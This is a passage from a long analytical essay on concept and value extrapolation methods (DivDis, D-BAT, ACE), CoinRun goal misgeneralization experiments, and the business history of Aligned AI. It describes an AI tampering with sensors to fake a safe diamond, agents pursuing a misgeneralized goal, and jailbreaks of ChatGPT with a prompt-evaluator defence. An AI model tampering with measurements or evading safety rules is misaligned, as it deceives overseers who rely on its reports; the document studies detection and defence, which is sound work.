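Suppose the rube factory receives equal numbers of red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs, all unlabelled. If both heads detect red objects, each head's output determines the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head detects red objects and the other detects cubes, their outputs are independent and the mutual information is zero. If one head outputs yes only for red objects and the other only for blue ones, the mutual information is again 1 bit. Lee et al. penalize dependence instead of agreement because two heads that always give opposite outputs still rely on the same feature.

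One test of DivDis, MNIST-CIFAR, closely resembles double MNIST. Each picture in the test, which other researchers introduced in 2020, joins a digit to a photograph. In the labelled pictures, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. When the unlabelled pictures mixed the pairs, DivDis identified the vehicle more than 75 per cent of the time, while standard training and two well-known robustness methods did no better than guessing.

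They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. They removed every labelled picture in which the bird and the background didn't match, which made the spurious correlation complete, and called the result Waterbirds-CC. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8 per cent. Using a few labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0, but DivDis scored 82.4. The penalty explains the gap, because neither member of the ordinary ensemble had learned to recognize the birds well enough to be worth choosing. This supports Armstrong's view that producing the right candidate is harder than selecting it, and it comes from researchers working on robustness.

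In tests with complete correlations, DivDis used four labels from the new setting to choose among its heads, and beat two other methods that used 128. It also did well on a naturally occurring shift, reaching 90.4 per cent accuracy on images of tumours from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7 for the best of five other methods.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, independently developed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains one model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. The penalty for each new example is

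−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives the answer 0. The bracket holds the probability that the models answer differently, so the penalty disappears when they are certain to disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues derived it from existing theory about adapting a model to a new setting. They didn't know how the new examples should be labelled, so they looked for the worst case, a model that fits the old labels and disagrees with the first model as much as possible.

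Both penalties work badly when most of the new data still fits the old correlation. Suppose 90 per cent of the factory's new shipment is ordinary red cubes and blue eggs, in equal numbers, and the rest is split evenly between blue cubes and red eggs. A head that counts red things and a head that counts cubes now agree on 90 per cent of the objects. Their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalizes the pair of heads its designers want. D-BAT penalizes the pair for every object on which they agree.

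### Solving CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated the failure that Aligned AI later set out to fix. Agents trained with a coin always at the right-hand wall ran past it when it was anywhere else. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, an ordinary remedy, made the agents miss it far less often, and more randomization reduced the misses further. The randomized levels rewarded agents for reaching the coin away from the right-hand end, so the two were no longer perfectly correlated.

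The experiments also showed that there were candidates besides the coin and the right-hand end. Agents of this type have an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. The coin's visibility made no significant difference to the critic's estimates.

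Armstrong and colleagues tested their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on this problem in 2023. It learned to distinguish rewarded situations from unrewarded ones in the original levels, using the last two frames of the game and the agent's last action. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward, moving mostly to the right and saving the first 50 time steps of each. It produced two candidate reward functions by comparing the new pictures with the old ones, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained in the new levels for 100,000 time steps with rewards from the chosen function. A cautious version didn't ask a person to choose and pursued the average of the two functions.

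| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 test levels, chance variation between levels would usually change a score by only about 0.2 points, which is too little to explain the improvement. But the paper gives only one score for each agent and doesn't report how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. Extra practice probably doesn't explain the gain either, since the extra 100,000 steps are only 0.05 per cent of the standard agent's training. The ACE agent's behaviour also changed in the intended way. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping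 against the wall.

The paper's title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, claims more than this. The best agent still missed the coin in 28.3 per cent of levels. Lava and monsters must have caused some of those misses, but the researchers didn't test an agent trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unknown how close ACE came to the best achievable score. ACE closed about 36 per cent of the gap between the simple baseline and a perfect score. In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues more modestly call success in one test environment a good start and hope it is a first step.

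Their statement that ACE used no new reward information is accurate for the cautious version. The stronger version did use some, because a person chose between two pictures, and that choice is information about the reward, even if it is only one bit.

Readers can tell little from the results about whether ACE differed from existing methods. The paper describes what happened before and after the two reward functions were produced, but it doesn't explain the algorithm that produced them, which it calls proprietary. Other researchers therefore could not reproduce that step or compare how it works with how DivDis works. The paper also doesn't test any rival diversification method. Armstrong and colleagues describe DivDis as related work and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied such methods to reinforcement learning. But the undisclosed step had to separate rewarded pictures from unrewarded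 ones in two different ways, which is the kind of classification DivDis was built for, and Aligned AI had already run DivDis on the happy faces. The experiment is good evidence that diversification can repair an agent's goal, but without a comparison to other methods it is no evidence that the repair required a new algorithm.

### How ACE works

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues published a version of ACE that others can inspect. Like DivDis, it trains several heads on labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. DivDis encourages disagreement by comparing the heads' answers over all the new data. ACE instead uses a lower bound on the mix rate, which the designers supply, and makes the heads disagree more strongly on just that share of the new examples.

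Suppose the factory has 100 unlabelled objects and the designers think that at least 10 of them mix rube and blegg features. By default, ACE picks five objects to train head 1 to output "no" and head 2 to output "yes", and five to train the reverse. To pick the first five, it scores every object by multiplying head 1's probability of "no" by head 2's probability of "yes", and takes the highest scores. If those probabilities are 70 per cent and 60 per cent, for example, the object scores 0.42. ACE picks the other five in the same way with the heads swapped, and leaves the remaining objects alone. It recalculates the scores at the next step, so small accidental differences between the heads can grow into different concepts.

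For two heads, the loss is

loss = L_S + Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_{i in top k_g} [ −log p₁(g₁ | xᵢ) − log p₂(g₂ | xᵢ) ]

L_S is the two heads' error on the labelled examples. The letter g stands for a pair of opposite answers, either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and k_g is the number of examples ACE selects for that pair, which is five in the factory. The weight λ_g sets how much the disagreement counts. Daniels and colleagues call this "confident and selective disagreement". It is selective because it applies only to the examples ACE selects, and confident because the loss keeps falling as each head's probability for its answer approaches 1.

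Their main theoretical argument is a proof that, when the heads have learned the right concepts, the disagreement part of ACE's loss can be zero as long as the lower bounds are no higher than the true rates. The disagreement part of DivDis's loss can be zero at only one mix rate, which is 50 per cent if each concept applies to half the examples, and D-BAT's can be zero only if the concepts disagree on every new example. In the shipment where 10 per cent of the objects were odd, DivDis penalized the right pair of heads by 0.53 bits, whereas ACE with a bound of 10 per cent or less would not penalize them.

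This is an advantage, but Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee success. Ordinary training passes the same test trivially, because it doesn't use the unlabelled examples and so never penalizes the right pair, but it also doesn't push the heads toward that pair.

### ACE against its rivals

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with complete spurious correlations, including versions of MNIST-CIFAR and Waterbirds-CC, and varied the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. With its lower bound set at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10 per cent but got worse as the rate rose. With the bound at 50 per cent, it did best at mix rates of 50 per cent or more and poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100, as the theory predicts. ACE therefore replaces a fixed assumption about the new data with an adjustable one that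 someone still has to set.

They also used the original Waterbirds, in which a few labelled pictures break the correlation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and how much it varied between runs.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
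| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with the higher bound and DivDis were about equally good at recognizing birds, but ACE was nearly 18 points better at learning the background as a separate concept. Although that difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a bird classifier, it would matter to someone who doesn't know in advance which concept people will want, which is the situation value extrapolation is meant for.

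The comparison also depends on how researchers tune each method. Lee et al. had reported 81.0 per cent for DivDis on the worst combination in Waterbirds, above both the 67.7 that Daniels and colleagues obtained for it and ACE's 70.9. Lee et al. tuned DivDis with labelled examples from the new setting, whereas Daniels and colleagues tuned it without any. The two experiments may differ in other ways too. ACE's lead over DivDis is thus clearest when researchers have no such labels for tuning.

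ACE can be tuned without labels, which is one of its strengths. Daniels and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between its loss on held-out data and its accuracy in the new setting. They also used this loss to estimate the mix rate. In theory, the loss should stay about the same as they raise the lower bound and get worse once the bound exceeds the true rate, so they can pick the highest bound before the loss gets worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on real photographs. But they admit that their cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, and they set it after looking at the true mix rates and test results.

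The algorithm doesn't determine which of its concepts people want. A user can provide a few labels from the new setting, as with DivDis, or keep all the heads and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In the main tests, the researchers matched heads to concepts using the true labels, so the scores measure how good the candidates were, not how well anyone could choose among them.

Prior knowledge can sometimes show which head to use. In *measurement tampering*, an AI interferes with sensors to hide a bad outcome, for example by making it look as if a diamond is still in its vault. Daniels and colleagues gave ACE trusted examples with accurate sensors, along with untrusted ones in which about 10 per cent of the apparent successes were fake. They knew that the AI never tampered when the diamond was safe, so any disagreement between the heads had to mean that the sensors were reporting a false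 success. By training for disagreement in that direction only, they knew in advance which head would track the diamond and which would track the sensors.

On the diamond task, ACE came within a percentage point of the best existing detector. On a task about generated stories, it did substantially better than two simple baselines but worse than that detector. It beat DivDis on both tasks. The existing detector looked for untrusted cases in which several sensors contradicted each other. ACE didn't use the untrusted sensor readings at all, so it might still work against an AI that tampers carefully enough to leave no contradictions. This is the 2025 experiment most relevant to AI safety, though its language models were small, with at most about a billion parameters.

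### Why disagreement is not enough

Another limit, according to Daniels and colleagues, is that heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing over something irrelevant. As long as both heads fit the labelled examples, nothing forces them to differ in a way that people care about. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* had studied this problem in DivDis and D-BAT two years earlier.

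It includes a proof that diversity alone does not guarantee a hypothesis that does better than chance. Suppose the factory has two new objects, a blue cube and a red egg, and the right answers are "yes" for the cube and "no" for the egg. The three other ways to answer are "no" and "yes", "yes" to both, and "no" to both. Any two of these agree on at most one object, so they are as diverse as the method requires, but each gets at most one of the two answers right, which is no better than guessing. Similarly, with 1,024 new pictures, 2,047 hypotheses can all fit the training data, disagree with one another on at least half of the new pictures, and do no better than chance.

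Diversification methods succeed in practice because a network's inductive bias excludes most of these useless hypotheses, so the choice of network matters a great deal. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that replacing the best combination of architecture and initial training with the second best could lower accuracy by as much as 20 points. No combination was best on both of the datasets tested, and a network's score on a standard photograph test didn't reliably predict how well it would do. More hypotheses didn't help. For one network, D-BAT's accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 57.1 per cent with both two and five hypotheses.

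The unlabelled data mattered just as much. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate moved away from the one that suited the method. The best network could also change with the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, only the unlabelled pictures changed, and guessing would score 50 per cent. With one unlabelled set, a simple network scored 89.2 per cent and a ResNet, a network designed for images, scored 56.7. With another set, the simple network scored 55.4 and the ResNet scored 77.0.

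These findings qualify Armstrong's lesson from double MNIST. A learner can use unlabelled data to detect which features no longer occur together, but only if it already tends to represent those features. A network that tends to represent the wrong features may divide the same images differently.

ACE was designed to cope better with different mix rates, but it still needs a suitable inductive bias. Training the heads to be confident pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" into gaps where there are few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such gaps. This assumption plays much the same role as the word "natural" in Armstrong's definition of splintering. The assumption is plausible for cubes and eggs, since the factory makes few objects that are halfway between them, but less plausible for fairness or honour,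 where difficult cases may fill the space between clear ones. The experiments used only one type of network for each task, so they don't test how much ACE depends on the choice of network.

### Which field the methods belong to

The 2025 paper mostly uses terms from robustness research, such as source and target distributions, spurious correlations and underspecification. It briefly mentions model splintering as what can happen when a model designed for one distribution is used on another. Daniels and colleagues class ACE, DivDis and D-BAT as methods of *domain adaptation*, the established study of how to adapt a model to a new setting using unlabelled data from it. ACE's main technical ingredient, training a model on its own most confident answers, comes from self-training, another established area. Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing more techniques from domain adaptation to stop heads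 from disagreeing over irrelevant features.

Researchers who had no theory of value splintering also reached the central idea, published it before Aligned AI did, and tested it on tasks with the same structure. This doesn't mean Aligned AI copied them, since work on the three methods overlapped and Armstrong reached the idea by thinking about goals. ACE's own contribution is a better rule for deciding where the heads should disagree. The rule doesn't refer to values and would be equally useful for birds, tumours or tanks.

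The experiments published by Aligned AI and its rivals don't test the abilities that a method specific to value splintering would need. In nearly all of them, the program has to separate two concepts, its inputs keep the same format, and the designers know the right answer. None of the programs has to carry a goal over to a new set of features or recognize that people haven't yet decided what they want. Existing methods would be most likely to fall short in those two cases.

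## What the company Aligned AI attempted and achieved

Armstrong and Gorman planned to spread value extrapolation through a business as well as papers, so they founded Aligned AI to sell it. The company's record offers another kind of evidence about whether value splintering is a distinct problem. If businesses had AI systems whose goals splintered in ways that ordinary robustness tools couldn't fix, some might have paid for a new kind of tool.

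Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong at a talk he was giving. She told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, that he argued an AI will misjudge what people want if it can learn only from their behaviour. They began doing research together, which led to the company.

Aligned AI was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* from Companies House, the British company register. The founders announced the company from Oxford in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Companies House lists it as a private limited company in the software business. When asked whether it was a British or an American benefit corporation, Armstrong replied only that it was based in the UK.

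A company's legal form matters if its investors and founders disagree. A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* recommended that any company with a purpose register as a public benefit corporation, so that everyone knows in advance that it is legally obliged to weigh its purpose alongside its investors' returns. It is unclear whether Aligned AI had this obligation.

### Alignment as a service

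The founders wanted alignment methods in use across the industry before anyone developed AGI. They planned to start by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. They argued that value extrapolation works on a small scale as well as a large one, because any company would like an algorithm that doesn't misbehave when its situation changes, and that becomes cautious and asks for guidance when its instructions are ambiguous. A warehouse owner, for instance, would want a robot trained in empty aisles to slow down when it first meets a person. Methods that worked on such robots could then be extended to more powerful systems.

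In March 2022 Armstrong and his colleagues took questions about the company for four days, and one reader asked why it wasn't a charity. Gorman answered that she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind and OpenAI would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. They intended Aligned AI to get the research into those other developers' systems. She also hoped a business could recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their salaries.

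The same reader asked why anyone would buy the product if governments didn't require it. Gorman compared it to computer-aided design software, which engineers would use even without regulation because they don't want their bridges to fall down. Similarly, companies want to avoid the bad publicity and legal settlements that follow when an AI goes wrong. Aligned AI would begin with research, which she likened to working out the principles of civil engineering, and later build those principles into a product.

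The comparison shows why a company might pay, but also two difficulties. Engineers already trust the theory of loads and materials behind design software, whereas the theory of value extrapolation did not yet exist. And a company has a financial reason to prevent harm only if it will have to pay for it. That reason is much stronger for a chatbot that insults customers than for a catastrophe, in which most of the victims would be outside the company and the company might not survive to compensate them.

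Armstrong also said that rapid progress in AI might produce a superintelligence before the company's work was ready, and that the work would become harder if the best algorithms became less interpretable. The company was looking for a principal machine-learning engineer and other senior staff who could move quickly from a theory to a model to a test and back.

### Early doubts

Some readers of the announcement couldn't tell what had changed. One, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, downvoted the post because it implied that Armstrong now knew how to align AI but didn't describe any new development. This reader would have welcomed a more modest announcement that he had some good ideas and a reason to pursue them as a business. Armstrong replied that the problem felt central to alignment and that his team had already produced some of the key concepts. Those are reasons to work on the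 problem, but they don't amount to the breakthrough the reader was asking about.

The service was also vaguely defined. Another reader asked which systems the company could already align and roughly what it would charge to align a language model with 20 billion parameters. Armstrong suggested contacting Gorman on LinkedIn.

A third reader liked what seemed to be the technical approach but was slightly worried about deployment, because immediate problems with customers' systems might take up time the founders had meant to spend on problems specific to AGI. This is a common risk for a company that sells a small version of what it ultimately wants to build, since work for paying customers comes with deadlines that the long-term work lacks.

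The most detailed commercial advice came from a commenter who suggested selling a package of "trustworthy AI services" that covered bias and privacy as well as alignment. Companies were already buying help with bias and privacy, so Aligned AI would only have to convince them that it was the best supplier, not that they needed an unfamiliar service. Companies also prefer to show their algorithms to as few outsiders as possible, which favours a single supplier. Competing ethical-AI consultancies might then have to offer alignment too, which would spread it further. The commenter advised hiring both researchers and people who were good at sales, and someone else suggested a partnership with an established consultancy. The founders agreed with the advice and said they would think about the ideas.

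One commenter was tentatively excited about Aligned AI's plan but expected that customers would need persuading to pay for alignment as a new service. The commenter thought it would sell better if it were packaged with things customers already knew.

### From extrapolation to chatbots

Aligned AI spent much of 2022 on concept extrapolation. It published the HappyFaces benchmark in July, and Leask and colleagues posted their experiment with tanks on the company's website in December.

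In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people immediately began to *jailbreak* it, or write prompts that get it to ignore its safety rules. On 6 December, within a week of the release, Armstrong and Gorman published a prompt evaluator, which uses a language model to judge whether a prompt is dangerous before the chatbot answers it. The evaluator seems to have interested readers more than the tank experiment, which was posted on the same forum six days later. Armstrong's list of posts shows 170 points from readers' votes and 85 comments for the evaluator, compared with 20 points and two comments for the tank experiment.

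The evaluator was public, and several readers sent in prompts that they thought it had misjudged. Gorman, posting on the forum as rgorman, answered some of them by running their prompts through ChatGPT and reporting that it produced nothing dangerous. Outsiders could not challenge the company's extrapolation algorithm in this way, because they had no way to run it.

Aligned AI's 2023 press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, describes the company's next tools, which dealt with bias. *faAIr* measures gender bias in large AI models and ranks the models by it, and *EquitAI* constrains a language model to produce text free of gender bias. According to the release, the two tools won a CogX prize in September 2023 for the best innovation in mitigating algorithmic bias. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an undated interview by the University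 of Oxford's enterprise programme, EnSpire Oxford, mentions another product, *ClassifAI*, but doesn't describe it.

| Product | Purpose | Established field |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt evaluator | Block attempts to jailbreak chatbots | Chatbot security |
| faAIr | Measure and rank gender bias in AI models | Fairness |
| EquitAI | Keep gender bias out of generated text | Fairness |
| ACE | Separate concepts that always occurred together in training | Robustness to distribution shift |

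All four can be connected to splintering, but only loosely. A language model that writes "she" for every nurse has learned a correlation that fails for male nurses. But its training text includes plenty of male nurses, so the correlation is incomplete and ordinary methods can use the exceptions. The press release presents successful jailbreaks as evidence that language models generalize badly. But the prompt evaluator depends on a language model already having a good enough concept of a dangerous request, and has no special method for extending that concept to new circumstances.

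By 2023, the company was selling or promoting much the same mixture the commenter had recommended. The products partly support the worry about distraction, since three of the four address problems with current language models that many others were working on. The founders considered the fourth product the most important.

### The publicity for ACE

In August 2023 Gorman told Lev-Ram that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle. Lev-Ram's profile describes Aligned AI as building an alternative to OpenAI, with a model that learns humanlike concepts. *Fortune* published the profile because its editors had chosen Gorman as one of a group of founders to attend its technology conference. The profile names no customers and gives no sales figures, so it is evidence of interest in the company but not of revenue.

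The company's largest burst of publicity came in late September, when it announced that ACE had overcome goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. Aligned AI said it was the first to surpass this benchmark, and Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries". She predicted self-driving cars that could travel from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen. The company also claimed in the release that 70 per cent of AI models never reach production or take too long to get there, and it blamed poor generalization. It offered no evidence for that explanation, and models also fail to reach production because they cost too much or nobody needs them. The only outside endorsement came from John Sviokla, a co-founder of an advisory firm that helps companies profit from generative AI.

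In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) gave a more careful account for *Fortune*, writing that the result would matter if it held up in real-world testing. He also reported the only public financial figures. Aligned AI had just raised $730,000 from angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, at a valuation of $24 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 3 per cent of the company. The valuation is based on what a few people would pay for a small share, so it is weak evidence of what the whole company could have sold for. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she had funded her ideas with angel investments and by bootstrapping, or running a business on the founders' own money and its early income.

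Kahn quoted only Gorman and Armstrong, and his description of the experiment differs from the paper in ways that make ACE look better. He wrote that the best previous software got the coin 59 per cent of the time. That score came from a standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained for comparison, and they tested no rival method. He also wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses about its goal and then tests which one better accounts for the new data. But the new levels gave no rewards to test them against, and a person chose the goal for the version that scored the 72 per cent Kahn reported. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues promised that the agent would eventually choose for itself, but they left this to later papers. Two years later, Daniels and colleagues still relied on a user's choice or on prior knowledge about the task.

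The press release has a similar gap. It emphasizes that ACE worked without new reward information, "just as a human would", but doesn't mention that a person picked the goal. Readers who saw only the publicity would have thought the company had solved the part of the problem it had left to human feedback.

Kahn's article shows how far the demonstration was from the promised uses. He began with the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and wrote that its software had seen pedestrians only on crosswalks in training. ACE had needed 50 examples with the coin in new places, though Armstrong said it made good progress with half as many. A car has to respond correctly to the first person it meets outside a crosswalk. Armstrong told Kahn the company was aiming for this immediate success. Kahn also reported that ACE had done very well on a test for detecting toxic language,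 but gave no score.

Gorman later discussed ACE and the bias tools on the London Futurists podcast. According to the podcast's notes, she had advised the EU, the UN, the OECD and the UK Parliament on AI. That advice may have had more influence than the products did, but the influence would have been on policy in general, and the notes don't connect it with value extrapolation.

### What happened after 2023

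Little is public about the company's business after 2023. Companies House recorded it as active when it filed its annual statement in March 2024. Its latest accounts at that point covered 2022, before the reported funding round, and its 2023 accounts were due by the end of September. It is unclear whether the company is still trading in late 2026, and there is no sign of a later funding round, a named customer or a revenue figure. Its website doesn't come up readily in searches, which could mean that the company has closed or that it has neglected the site.

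The company seems to have stayed small. In the Oxford interview, Gorman named only Armstrong and Sophia Metz, an entrepreneur then studying for an executive MBA, as people she had brought onto the team. Oliver Daniels-Koch, who was ready to answer questions for the company in March 2022, listed a different employer on the CoinRun paper the next year. Armstrong and Gorman are the only people who list Aligned AI as their affiliation on that paper and on two from 2025. Their co-authors were mostly at universities. The company may have had other employees, since engineers and salespeople often don't write papers, but these affiliations suggest that it had no large research staff.

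The founders continued to publish under the company's name. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (January 2025) returned to prompt evaluation in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, as a defence against jailbreaks that try many small variations of a prompt. Gorman's profile also lists a post on using prompt evaluation to combat bioweapons research. The founders' other work that year included *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, on the behaviour of a fine-tuned language model.

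The full description of ACE appeared in September 2025, so they had not abandoned concept extrapolation. Daniels and colleagues marked the algorithm "patent pending" in a footnote, and Gorman had told Kahn the same thing two years earlier. EnSpire Oxford says ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI became patents and products, but the patent for ACE, at least, was still an application in 2025.

It is also unclear whether any other company or laboratory has taken up concept extrapolation by name. The term has at least reached the founders' academic co-authors, since four of the six people who wrote the 2025 paper were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, CentraleSupélec in France, or Oxford. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, uses a closely related name. One reader of the post struggled to imagine a design that would make an AI's morality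 increase with its capabilities.

Counting the people who use the term "concept extrapolation" would understate the idea's reach, because an engineer who fixed a classifier with DivDis or D-BAT would have no reason to use that term.

### What a company's record can show

The products fit the view that value splintering has no market of its own. Every product the company described publicly belongs to a field where customers could already find suppliers or free research. The sales pitch fits that view too, since Aligned AI promised what any robustness company would: less testing, less retraining and fewer failures in unfamiliar environments. The company also held that safety and capability don't conflict, because a more precise and controllable AI is also more powerful. Armstrong made a similar point in the title of a November 2023 post, where he wrote that alignment can improve generalization.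 If so, every AI company already has a commercial reason to work on the problem, which makes it harder to argue that the problem will be neglected without a special program.

However, sales pitches are written for buyers, so a founder who believed that value splintering was an entirely new problem would still describe it to a car manufacturer in terms of unfamiliar streets. The choice of products may also reflect what a very small company could build and sell quickly after ChatGPT appeared.

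The secrecy around ACE hurt the scientific case more, because until the 2025 paper outsiders couldn't check whether ACE did anything that DivDis could not. That comparison would have been far more informative than any sales figure. Startups whose main asset is an algorithm normally keep it secret, but the company had applied for a patent by September 2023, and publishing an invention after applying doesn't usually endanger the application. The company may still have wanted to keep competitors from copying the method.

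Secrecy also fit poorly with the reason for founding a company. Gorman had wanted alignment methods to reach everybody, including developers outside the largest laboratories. Customers could have received ACE as a product without knowing how it worked, but there is no public evidence that any did. The published paper gave other developers their first real chance to use it, and academic researchers could have written such a paper without a company.

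Even complete business results would be weak evidence about whether value splintering is a distinct problem. Most startups fail, as a participant in the discussion of *There should be more alignment driven startups* conceded. Suppose that 90 per cent of startups fail when they work on a distinct problem, and 95 per cent fail when they work on a familiar one under a new name. Someone who began with even odds that value splintering was distinct should lower that probability only to about 49 per cent if a company devoted to it failed, and raise it to about 67 per cent if the company succeeded by selling value extrapolation. Success from selling a tool for measuring gender bias would not be evidence either way. Too little is known about Aligned AI's outcome to count it as a success or a failure.

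A more useful commercial result would be a customer who had tried the standard methods for distribution shift, found that they failed, and then fixed the problem with a method designed for splintering. Such a customer might be hard to find even if splintering is a real problem. Companies pay to prevent failures that are costing them money, and in 2022 and 2023 these were mostly familiar ones, such as a medical classifier that detects the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung. A company selling a remedy for AI systems that revise their own concepts, or that have to act on questions people haven't settled, would have had few customers in 2023, even if the remedy worked.
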